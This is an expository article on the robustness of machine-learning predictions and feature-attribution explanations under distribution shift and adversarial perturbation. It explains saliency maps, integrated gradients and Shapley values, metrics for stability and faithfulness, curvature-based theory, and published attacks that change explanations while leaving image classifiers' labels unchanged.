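# Robustness of explanations and of predictions under distribution shift and adversarial attack

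## What does it mean for a prediction or an explanation to be robust?

A machine-learning model maps an input, such as a medical image or a loan application, to an output, such as a diagnosis or a decision. Modern models do this with millions of learned numbers that people can't interpret directly, so researchers have built methods that supply an explanation alongside the output. The explanation may be a heat map over the image, a ranking of the features that mattered, or a few sentences of reasons. A prediction is robust if it stays correct when the input changes in ways that should make no difference. An explanation can be robust in a similar sense, and a system can have either property without the other.

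*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes a medical case in which the explanation changes but the prediction does not. A classifier labels a tissue image malignant, and a saliency map (a heat map that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output) highlights one section of it. The doctor may well take the biopsy there. The classifier also correctly labels a second image malignant, but the map highlights a quite different section, even though no human could tell the two images apart. Anyone who tested only the labels would call the system robust, yet the doctor would have no way to choose between the two sections. The scenario is hypothetical, but the same paper reports such pairs made from ordinary photographs.

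### How inputs change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. It can happen when a hospital replaces its scanner or a bank starts lending in another country. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution. In *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) also count everyday image noise, such as the grain in a low-light photograph, as a distribution shift because it makes the test data differ from the training data.

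An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by optimisation to cause a particular failure. In most of the literature the failure is a wrong label, but it can also be a wrong explanation. The attacker works within a budget, usually written ε (epsilon), that limits the distance between the original input and the altered one. With the L∞ distance, a popular choice, every pixel may change but none by more than ε. The L2 distance is straight-line distance, and the L0 distance counts how many pixels differ.

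An attack searches for the worst change within the budget, which chance would almost never produce. A model can therefore perform well on noisy photographs and still fail badly under attack.

### How the main methods compute an explanation

Most of the methods are feature attributions, which give every input feature (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest is the input gradient. For each pixel, it computes how fast the network's score for the predicted class would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. The pixels with the largest rates of change appear brightest on the saliency map.

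Explanations based on gradients can miss an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the explanation gives x no credit, although x produced the whole output.

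Their own method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. It averages the gradients along this path and multiplies each feature's average gradient by the total change in that feature. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives x a score of 1, which equals the full change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

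*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for image networks. The method works on the network's last convolutional layer, which consists of feature maps that each record where some pattern appears in the picture. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the older networks mentioned in the paper) and shows regions rather than pixels.

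Shapley values come from game theory. They are computed by switching features one by one from their baseline values to their actual values and recording how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The number of orders grows rapidly as features are added, so practical tools, of which SHAP is the best known, estimate the average. Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even on a simple function. For example, if the output is the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

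LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by removing words or image patches, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original input. This linear model is called a surrogate model because it imitates the model being explained, and its coefficients serve as the explanation.

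A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different answer, without giving any scores. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) gives the example of a loan request that the bank would have accepted if the applicant had a higher income.

### What testers measure

The robustness of predictions is easy to score because the test data come with correct answers. Under distribution shift, testers report accuracy on the new data beside accuracy on the old. Under attack, they search for a change to each test input, within the budget, that makes the prediction wrong, and count the inputs for which they find none. *ABE* (2025), a paper on attribution methods, adopts this kind of count, arguing that absolute robustness does not exist in practice. The count can overstate robustness,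 since a stronger attack may succeed on more inputs. A certified defence avoids this problem with a mathematical guarantee that the classification stays the same for every input within a certain range.

Nobody has a correct explanation to mark the others against. Testers therefore compare an explanation with another explanation, or with the model's behaviour. Suppose a lender's model uses five features, and an attribution method gives these scores for an application before and after a trivial edit:

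| Feature | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Debt | 0.25 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Years in job | 0.20 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Age | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Postcode | 0.05 | 5 | 0.27 | 2 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that are the same before and after. With k = 3, the top features are income, debt and years in job before, and income, postcode and debt after. Two of the three match, so the overlap is 67%. It would be 100% with k = 1, 50% with k = 2, and always 100% with k = 5, because that includes every feature.

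Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ordering and runs from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). The five ranks have moved by 0, 1, 2, 0 and 3 places. The squares of these moves sum to 14, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 14)/(5 × 24) = 0.30. The same pair of explanations is therefore two-thirds preserved on one measure and weakly correlated on the other, so a reader needs to know which measure a figure comes from. In images, importance can shift from one pixel to its neighbour, which lowers both figures even though the map looks the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, report the criticism that ranking measures can penalise changes in attribution unfairly.

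*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure called max-sensitivity, which does not use ranks. It is the largest distance between the explanation at an input and the explanation at any other input within a given radius. In the loan application above, the two columns of scores are 0.27 apart. Max-sensitivity would be the largest such distance over all possible small edits, and in practice testers estimate it by sampling.

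Deletion tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour. The tester removes the highest-scoring features, by blacking out pixels or cutting words, and runs the model again. If the explanation was accurate, the output should drop sharply, and removing the lowest-scoring features should hardly change it. Yeh and colleagues generalise this idea into a measure called infidelity. It uses the attribution scores to forecast how much the output will change when the input is altered, then averages the squared difference between the forecast and actual changes over many alterations. A perfect explanation scores zero. Infidelity and max-sensitivity have since become standard measures, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods.

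An infidelity score depends on which alterations the tester chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is the best possible explanation when the tester changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, and that Shapley values are best under a different choice of alterations. A photograph with blacked-out pixels may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone.

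### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Rank correlation, top-k overlap and max-sensitivity measure explanation stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Deletion tests and infidelity are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used. Some papers use the name "fidelity" for their measure of faithfulness. Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

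A perfectly stable explanation is easy to build, but it can be false. Suppose the lender's model scores employees by their income and self-employed people by their savings, and the explanation tool prints "income" for everybody. The explanation is false for every self-employed applicant, but no edit to an application, malicious or otherwise, will ever change it, so its top-k overlap is 100% and its max-sensitivity is zero.

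Infidelity detects this. Suppose a self-employed applicant's income and savings both equal 1 on some scale, and her score equals her savings. The tool attributes 1 to income and 0 to savings, which implies that removing income would lower the score by 1 and removing savings would not change it. In fact, removing income does not change the score, and removing savings lowers it by 1. The squared error is 1 in both cases, whereas a correct attribution would have an error of 0. Yeh and colleagues make the general point that the explanation with the lowest possible sensitivity is a "vacuous constant explanation".

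An explanation can be the same for every input and still be exactly right, as the gradient of a linear model is. The tool is flawed because its output has no connection to the model, so it would still print "income" if the model were replaced with a different one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates a check along these lines that Adebayo and colleagues devised in 2018. If randomising a model's weights leaves a method's output unchanged, the method explains nothing about the model.

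Plausibility can also be mistaken for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model made the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's belief has legal consequences. The paper also describes a hypothetical text system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because a nice-looking explanation signals a correct answer, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Neither users' approval nor their improved performance is therefore evidence of faithfulness.

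Researchers have not settled what counts as evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most papers still define faithfulness informally or through one particular test. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

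### Four outcomes of a stress test

To test robustness, testers can compare an input with a slightly altered copy and record whether the prediction changed and whether the explanation changed. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write f for the model and g for the explanation. In this notation, the pathology case is f(x) ≈ f(x′) with g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′), meaning that the prediction stays about the same but the explanation changes. Attacks and added noise produce the altered copy this test needs. Patients at a new hospital have no earlier versions to compare with, so testers can only compare averages over the old and new data.

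The table assumes that the original prediction was right and that the alteration has left the right answer as it was.

| Prediction | Explanation | Has the prediction failed? | Has the explanation failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | No | No, if it was faithful to begin with and the model's computation has not changed |
| Kept | Changed | No | Yes, if the model reached both outputs in the same way |
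| Changed | Kept | Yes | Yes, if the computation changed in a respect that the explanation claims to cover |
| Changed | Changed | Yes | No, if the new explanation is faithful to the new output |

The conditions in the last column come from what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, which is that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. "Reasoning" here means whatever computation leads to the output. They report that researchers rely on this assumption, but leave open whether it is true.

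An explanation can be right to change even when the prediction stays the same. A network might label one photograph a dog mainly because of the ears and a near-copy a dog mainly because of the snout, and the attribution should then move from the ears to the snout. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, cite experimental evidence that attribution scores sometimes change because the model's reasoning has changed. Kiourti and colleagues try to account for this by comparing explanations only between inputs on which the network's raw score for the predicted class stays within a set margin. They don't rely on visual similarity alone because a network can treat images that look alike to a person very differently. In one of their examples, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel produced copies that looked much like the original, but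 the network misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Their condition reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because two different computations can still produce the same score.

When the explanation itself is at fault, it can cause concrete harm even though the prediction is right. Vadillo and colleagues describe a model that correctly rejects a loan request but supplies the wrong reason, so the applicant never learns which deficiency to fix.

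When a prediction changes but its explanation does not, anyone who checks only the explanation will miss the change. Manna and Sett argue that if the prediction has flipped, something in the computation must have changed, and a faithful attribution should reflect it. They offer this as a necessary test, so an explanation that fails is suspect, but one that passes may still be unfaithful. The argument is weaker near a decision threshold, where a drop in probability from 51% to 49% flips the label even though almost nothing has changed inside the model. Manna and Sett incidentally exclude such marginal flips, because they accept an altered text only if the model is at least 70% confident in its new answer, a cut-off they use to screen out texts unlike the training data. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues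 (2026) showed that an attacker can force classifiers of heart traces and other time series into a chosen wrong class while keeping the explanation close to a chosen reference. They concluded that explanation stability is a misleading proxy for the robustness of the decision.

An explanation can legitimately stay the same when the prediction changes. Selvaraju and colleagues cite as a strength of Grad-CAM that its maps are robust to adversarial images, which by definition change the prediction. A map for the class "dog" may rightly still highlight the dog after the network stops predicting "dog". Using the same map to explain the network's new, wrong label would need a separate justification.

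If both the prediction and the explanation change, the explanation may have worked as intended, since it now describes a computation that has gone wrong. But Vadillo and colleagues point out that an explanation that fits the wrong class can still mislead people by making them more confident in the wrong answer.

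## How can an explanation change when the prediction does not?

Many different feature attributions, each a list of numbers, can accompany the same output, which is a single number. For explanations based on gradients, the output is like the height of a hillside and the explanation is like its slope. Someone who walks along a contour line stays at the same height, but the direction of steepest ascent can change with every step. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) describes attacks in these terms. An attack on a prediction pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, while an attack on an explanation moves the image along the contour of that boundary, so the class stays the same.

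### Slope and curvature

Let S(x) be the network's score for the predicted class and δ a small change to the input x. The score changes by about ∇S · δ, where ∇S is the gradient, the list of slopes that a saliency map displays. The dot means multiplying each feature's slope by the change in that feature and adding the results. The gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j increases. The score can therefore stay almost the same while the gradient shown in the saliency map changes a lot.

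For example, the function S(x) = x1 + 50·x2² has a slope of 1 for the first feature and 100·x2 for the second. At the input (1, 0), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the explanation gives all the importance to the first feature. The only non-zero entry of H is 100, so raising x2 by 0.01 changes the gradient by Hδ = (0, 100 × 0.01) = (0, 1), to (1, 1). The two features now look equally important, although the output has risen only from 1 to 1.005. An attacker could keep the output at exactly 1 by also lowering x1 by 0.005, which would leave the gradient at (1, 1).

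With a step one-tenth as long, the gradient would change a tenth as much (0.1), but the output would change only a hundredth as much (0.00005). An edit too small to affect the prediction can therefore still affect the explanation. Limiting the slopes of a network limits how far its output can move, but does not limit its curvature.

### What happens at a corner

The score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its curvature, H, is zero almost everywhere. The gradient is constant within each linear piece and changes abruptly when the input crosses a boundary between pieces. Ghorbani and colleagues identify inputs near these boundaries as especially fragile.

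The function S(x) = max(x1, x2) has one such corner. A network can compute it as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), which leaves the output at 1.00. The baseline is (0, 0). The table also includes leave-one-out, which sets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output drops.

| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Distance between the two |
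|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.414 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.414 |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.014 |
| Leave-one-out | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0.014 |

The gradient flips because a tiny change to either number affects the output only if that number is the larger one. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, but this doesn't prevent the flip, because the straight path from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99) lies entirely where x1 is larger. The average is therefore also (1, 0).

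Switching on x1 first raises the output from 0 to 1.00, and x2 then adds nothing. Switching on x2 first raises the output to 0.99, and x1 then adds 0.01. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives Shapley values of (1.00 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505 for x1 and (0 + 0.99)/2 = 0.495 for x2. At the second point, the Shapley values are 0.495 for x1 and 0.505 for x2.

The input moved by a straight-line distance of 0.014. The Shapley values moved by the same distance, and the gradient moved 100 times as far. If the two inputs were (1.000, 0.999) and (0.999, 1.000), the Shapley values would move by only 0.0014, but the gradient would still flip completely. A rank-based measure would not show this difference between the methods, because all four methods reverse the order of the two features, so Spearman's correlation is −1 and the top-1 overlap is zero in every row.

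Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, explain why Shapley values cannot jump in this example. They study methods that remove features and record the effect on the output, including Shapley values, leave-one-out and LIME. Such methods calculate their scores from the model's outputs and never use its slopes. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the distance the input moves, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Lin and colleagues prove that, for d features, the Shapley values then obey

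change in explanation ≤ 2√d · L · change in input.

In the example, d = 2 and L = 1, so a move of 0.014 can change the Shapley values by at most 0.04. A similar guarantee for a gradient explanation would require the gradient to be Lipschitz continuous, which it is not at a corner.

The formula holds when the tool replaces removed features with baseline values or with random draws from the data. If the tool instead fills them in with values that typically accompany the remaining features, the constant L becomes L + 2BM, where B bounds the size of the output and M measures how quickly those typical values change as the remaining features change. M can be large when some features almost determine others.

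This guarantee is of little use for a large image classifier. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, which makes 2√d about 776, and L takes a lot of computation to determine for a realistic network. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are overly conservative in many cases. They still show that a limit on how fast the output can change also limits the change in Shapley values, whereas a gradient explanation needs a second, separate limit.

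An explanation can also be stable because its scores are tiny. In the table, leave-one-out is as stable as Shapley values, but its scores account for only 0.01 of an output of 1.00, because when either number is removed, the other nearly makes up for it.

### A bound on how far the map can turn

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned the picture of the contour line into a theorem. All the inputs that give a network the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. Dividing the gradient by its own length gives an arrow of length 1, which preserves the relative importance of the pixels. As the input moves along the surface, the arrow turns, and it turns faster where the surface bends more sharply. The theorem states that

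‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀).

Here p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same output, h is the arrow at each input, and d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. λmax is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so a circle of radius 0.01 has curvature 100. Over a quarter of that circle, a distance of 0.0157, the arrow turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This is a change of 1.41, which is within the bound of 100 × 0.0157 = 1.57.

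The path along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that two nearly identical images can therefore have drastically different explanations.

Their proof shows that the curvature equals the second derivatives divided by the length of the gradient, so where the output is nearly flat, a small second derivative is enough to change the map's direction. If the earlier function were S(x) = 0.1·x1 + 50·x2², the same step of 0.01 in x2 would change the gradient from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 1). Nearly all the importance would move to the second feature, instead of being split equally as before. This is why the theorem requires the gradient to be longer than some fixed minimum. The constant C depends on that minimum and on the network's weights.

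The remaining symbol, β, describes how sharp the corners are. The theorem doesn't apply to a ReLU network directly, because the curvature at a corner is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, defined as (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)). A large β gives a tight bend that closely resembles a ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle one. Using softplus in the formula for max(x1, x2) has this effect at the same two inputs:

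| β | Output at both points | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| 100 | 1.003 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| 1 | 1.688 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

At β = 1 the two gradients differ only in the third decimal place. Smoothing has made the explanation more stable, but it has also raised the output from 1.00 to 1.69, so this is the gradient of a noticeably different function. That matters for the defence that Dombrowski and colleagues base on smoothing.

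The theorem gives an upper bound on how much the explanation can change, so it can't show that a large change will occur. The paper's experiments show that large changes do occur in real networks, where attacks made explanation maps resemble arbitrary targets while typically changing the output by about 0.001. The proof covers only the gradient method, although the attacks also worked on others. The paper calls curvature only "one important culprit".

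### Why many inputs make it worse

In the examples so far, the curvature was large or the input lay next to a corner. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the number of input features also matters, because tiny changes to many features can add up. They analyse the simplest network with any curvature, S(x) = g(w·x), which multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and applies a curved function g. A linear model would not show the effect, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

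The gradient of this network is g′(w·x)·w, and a perturbation δ changes it by g″(w·x)·(w·δ)·w. Dividing the change by the original gradient gives the relative change in each feature's score:

relative change = (w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. To make w·δ as large as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Then w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If all d weights are equal in size and the weight vector has length 1, that sum is √d. With ε = 0.001, w·δ is therefore 0.01 in a network with 100 inputs and about 0.39 in one with 150,528. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that g′ and g″ do not grow in the same way, because training and preprocessing keep the lengths of w and x roughly fixed.

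The result depends on how the budget is defined. Changing 150,528 inputs by 0.001 each moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.39, and this distance increases with the number of inputs, which is why the effect grows. If the budget limited the straight-line distance to ε instead, w·δ could never exceed ε, however many inputs there were. Ghorbani and colleagues found the small images in CIFAR-10 harder to attack than the larger ones in ImageNet, which is consistent with this argument, although they also used a different network for each.

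The argument has a more serious gap, because the formula for the relative change is the same for every feature, so every score grows or shrinks by the same percentage. If three features have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and all rise by 39%, dividing by the new total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise their maps this way before comparing them, so a one-layer network would show no change. As the paper notes, the perturbation that changes this network's gradient most also changes its prediction most. Explaining how a map can be rearranged while the prediction stays the same requires a more complex network.

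In an appendix they analyse a network with one hidden layer, S(x) = v1·g(w1·x) + … + vh·g(wh·x), whose h hidden units have weight vectors at right angles to one another. The prediction changes fastest along the gradient, which is a weighted sum of all these vectors. The explanation changes fastest along the weight vector of the single unit with the strongest curvature. Moving the input in that direction changes only that unit's contribution to the explanation, which shifts the relative importance of the pixels. If 100 hidden units contribute equally to the gradient, the angle between the two directions is about 84 degrees.

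Ghorbani and colleagues also measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, on a network retrained with softplus so that second derivatives would exist. They made the same comparison on 200 photographs of flowers for influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training examples that affected it most. They published the angles as histograms, with no average, and concluded that the fragility of an explanation "can be orthogonal" to the fragility of a prediction. Two randomly chosen directions among the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image are typically within a degree or so of a right angle, so an angle near 90 degrees would mean only that the two weaknesses are roughly unrelated. That is enough for an attacker to change the explanation without changing the prediction.

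### A changed prediction forces Shapley values to change

Exact Shapley values rule out the opposite case, in which the prediction changes but the explanation does not. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proves this from a property called efficiency, which means that the scores for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus its average output. If the output changes while the average stays fixed, at least one score must change. Integrated gradients have the same property relative to a baseline, since their scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline output. Plain gradients can stay the same when the prediction changes. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x1 + x2 is (1, 1) everywhere.

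The proof guarantees that some score will change, but the change may be too small for a person to see on the map. If a probability falls by 0.5, the scores must fall by 0.5 in total, but that loss could be spread across 150,528 inputs, at about 0.000003 each.

Mougan and colleagues use the model f(x) = x1 + x2 to show that explanations can change across a whole data set while the predictions do not. In the training data, x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x2 between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both cases, so comparing only the predictions would not reveal the swap.

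For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the training average. The training averages here are 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2. A typical case from each data set then has these scores:

| Data | Typical input | Output | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| New | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | (+1, −1) |

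The outputs follow a triangular distribution between 1 and 3, with values near 2 the most common. The 2023 paper describes them as uniform between 0 and 3. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives the correct range but also calls the distribution uniform. These mistakes don't affect the conclusion, which depends only on the two data sets giving the same distribution.

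The Shapley values change in this example because they measure how far each feature lies from its usual value, and those distances have changed while their sum has not. Curvature does not cause the change, because the model is linear and H is zero everywhere. A gradient explanation would therefore be identical for every case in both data sets. Mougan and colleagues use the sensitivity of Shapley values to such shifts to monitor deployed models when correct answers are unavailable.

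### What is at fault when the explanation changes?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that when a saliency map changes, it may accurately reflect a change in the network's computation. A saliency map is supposed to measure how sensitive the network is at one particular input, and a perturbed input is a different input. If the map is correct at both, they argue, the method has worked and the network itself is fragile. The max example supports them. At (1.00, 0.99), raising x1 by 0.001 raises the output by 0.001, and raising x2 by 0.001 has no effect. At (0.99, 1.00) the reverse is true, so the gradient is correct at both points. The same check can be run on a real model by slightly changing the highlighted features at both inputs and recording the outputs.

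But the gradient is accurate only for very small changes. If x1 falls from 1.00 to 0.50, the gradient implies that the output will drop by 0.50, but it drops by only 0.01, to 0.99. A doctor or a loan applicant usually wants to know about changes of a meaningful size, and the gradient at a single point can be badly wrong about those. The defence of saliency maps therefore holds for the very small changes they were designed to measure, but the user may be asking about larger ones.

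Part of the problem is the format of the explanation, which gives each input a single score. In the max example, removing x1 lowers the output by 0.01, removing x2 lowers it by nothing, and removing both lowers it by 1.00. No pair of scores can match all three results, because 0.01 and 0 do not add up to 1.00. Leave-one-out matches the separate removals, while Shapley values and integrated gradients match the joint removal. The methods therefore disagree even though each computes its own formula correctly.

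The network may also be sensitive in directions that never matter in practice. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that even when a function's values are fixed on the surface where realistic data lie, its slopes perpendicular to that surface can take any value. Two networks can therefore agree on every realistic image but have very different gradients, and each gradient can correctly describe its own network.

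Developers can cause a similar change without altering the input. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) examines classifiers that use different measures of distance between data points. It warns that explanations obtained with one measure may not be interchangeable with those obtained with another, even when the classifiers perform similarly. Classifiers with similar performance can also decide individual cases differently. The paper found that reducing the number of dimensions could make two measures describe the data more similarly but make their classifiers agree less on individual cases. Two explanations may therefore differ because the models work differently.

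A second possible fault is a noisy estimate. The theorems about Shapley values assume exact calculation, but 20 features can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and tools commonly sample only a few of these orders. The max example has only two orders, and x1 receives a credit of 1.00 in one and 0.01 in the other. An estimate from 100 randomly drawn orders would typically be off by about 0.05, and the difference between two independent estimates by about 0.07. That is seven times the true change of 0.01 between the two inputs, so most of the apparent change would come from sampling. Reducing the typical error in the difference to half the true change would take nearly 20,000 orders for each input.

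A tester can detect this problem by running the explainer twice on the same input. If those two explanations differ as much as the explanations of two different inputs, the tester has no evidence that the model's behavior differed between the two inputs. Using the same sampled orders for both inputs can also help. In the max example, this removes all the noise from the comparison, because x1's credit falls by exactly 0.01 in either order. A plain gradient involves no sampling, so sampling noise cannot explain its jump at the corner.

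The explainer's reference data may also be out of date. In the example from Mougan and colleagues, the scores of +1 and −1 come from comparing a new case with the training averages. If the operator updated the reference to the averages of the new data, the same case would score (0, 0), even though the input, the model and the prediction had not changed. Neither explanation is wrong, since each compares the case with different data, but a reader who doesn't know which reference the tool uses could easily mistake the update for a change in the model.

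A surrogate model can give the wrong explanation after the inputs shift, even when its prediction is nearly right. Suppose someone fits a surrogate to max(x1, x2) using only cases in which x1 is larger. It will learn that the output equals x1, which is exactly right for those cases. At (0.2, 1.0), it predicts 0.2 when the true output is 1.0, so a tester who compares the two will see the problem at once. At (0.99, 1.00), it predicts 0.99, an error of only 1%, but it still attributes the output to x1 when x2 determines it.

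## What happens to explanations when an attacker alters the input?

Theory shows that an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in real networks and how small a change to the input is enough. Ghorbani and colleagues ran the founding experiment on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They explained each label with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the score back through the network by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. They then looked for a near-copy of each photograph that kept its label but had a different saliency map.

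### Random noise and optimised noise

The baseline raised or lowered every pixel at random by the full budget. With a budget of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an average of less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods.

The figure sounds worse than it is. Two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, because 1,000 pixels are about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. The maps also kept their overall shape under random noise, and most of the changes were local. A doctor looking at the heat map might not notice any difference, but the changes would affect a program that read off the top pixels.

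The optimised attacks did far more damage. The attacker starts with the original photograph and computes which direction to change each pixel to make the map less like the original map. Each round moves every pixel by 0.5 in its computed direction, then brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the allowed limit. After 300 rounds, the attacker keeps the copy whose map changed most among those that still have the original label. These directions can't be computed from a ReLU network's second derivatives, so Ghorbani and colleagues computed the steps on a softplus version of the network and used the resulting images to attack the original network.

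The attacks had three goals. The first was to lower the importance of the pixels originally ranked highest, and the second was to move the importance map's centre of mass as far as possible. These two attacks did about equally well on top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation, but moving the centre of mass changed the look of the map more. The third was to shift importance to a region the attacker chose. In one example, the network still correctly labelled a photograph "trailer truck", but all three explanation methods highlighted a cloud above the truck. There is no average result for this attack because each image needs its own target region. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack.

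For any one trained network, there is a limit to how much a small perturbation can change the attribution map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore overstates this work and that of Dombrowski and colleagues when it says, as a general result, that the change can be arbitrarily large while the prediction barely moves. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces and therefore a finite number of gradients, which limits how far apart two of them can be. Ghorbani and colleagues also scaled each map so that its scores added up to 1, and the total difference between two such maps can never exceed 2. They found that the important pixels can move to a different part of the picture, which is still a serious problem for someone choosing where to take a biopsy.

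### Attacks on influence functions

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which identify the training examples that most affected a prediction. Their network classified roses and sunflowers with 97.5% validation accuracy. Their single-step attack changed each pixel by up to 8 in the direction that most reduced the influence of the top three training images. Across 200 test photographs, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

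The damage went well beyond the attack's three targets, although removing those and leaving the other two in place could have been enough to produce this number. The whole ranking of the training images after the attack was essentially uncorrelated with the ranking before it. Random noise of about the same size lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8. Breaking influence functions therefore required an optimiser, whereas random noise was enough to scramble the top pixels of a saliency map.

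In one case, the attack increased the network's confidence that a photograph showed a sunflower. But it changed the most influential training images from similar-looking sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses. Anyone who used those images to check the network's reasoning would have lost trust in a correct answer.

### A changed prediction behind an unchanged explanation

An attacker may instead want a wrong prediction with an explanation that looks normal. Such attacks matter because researchers had hoped to use explanations to detect attacks on predictions. Attackers who knew how earlier detectors worked could often get around them, so Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017), in *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, proposed a detector that compares an input's explanation with its classification. An altered photograph still looks like the original to a person, so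 an explanation that no longer fits the label may be a sign of tampering. They reported that the detector worked on benchmark data sets and attacks.

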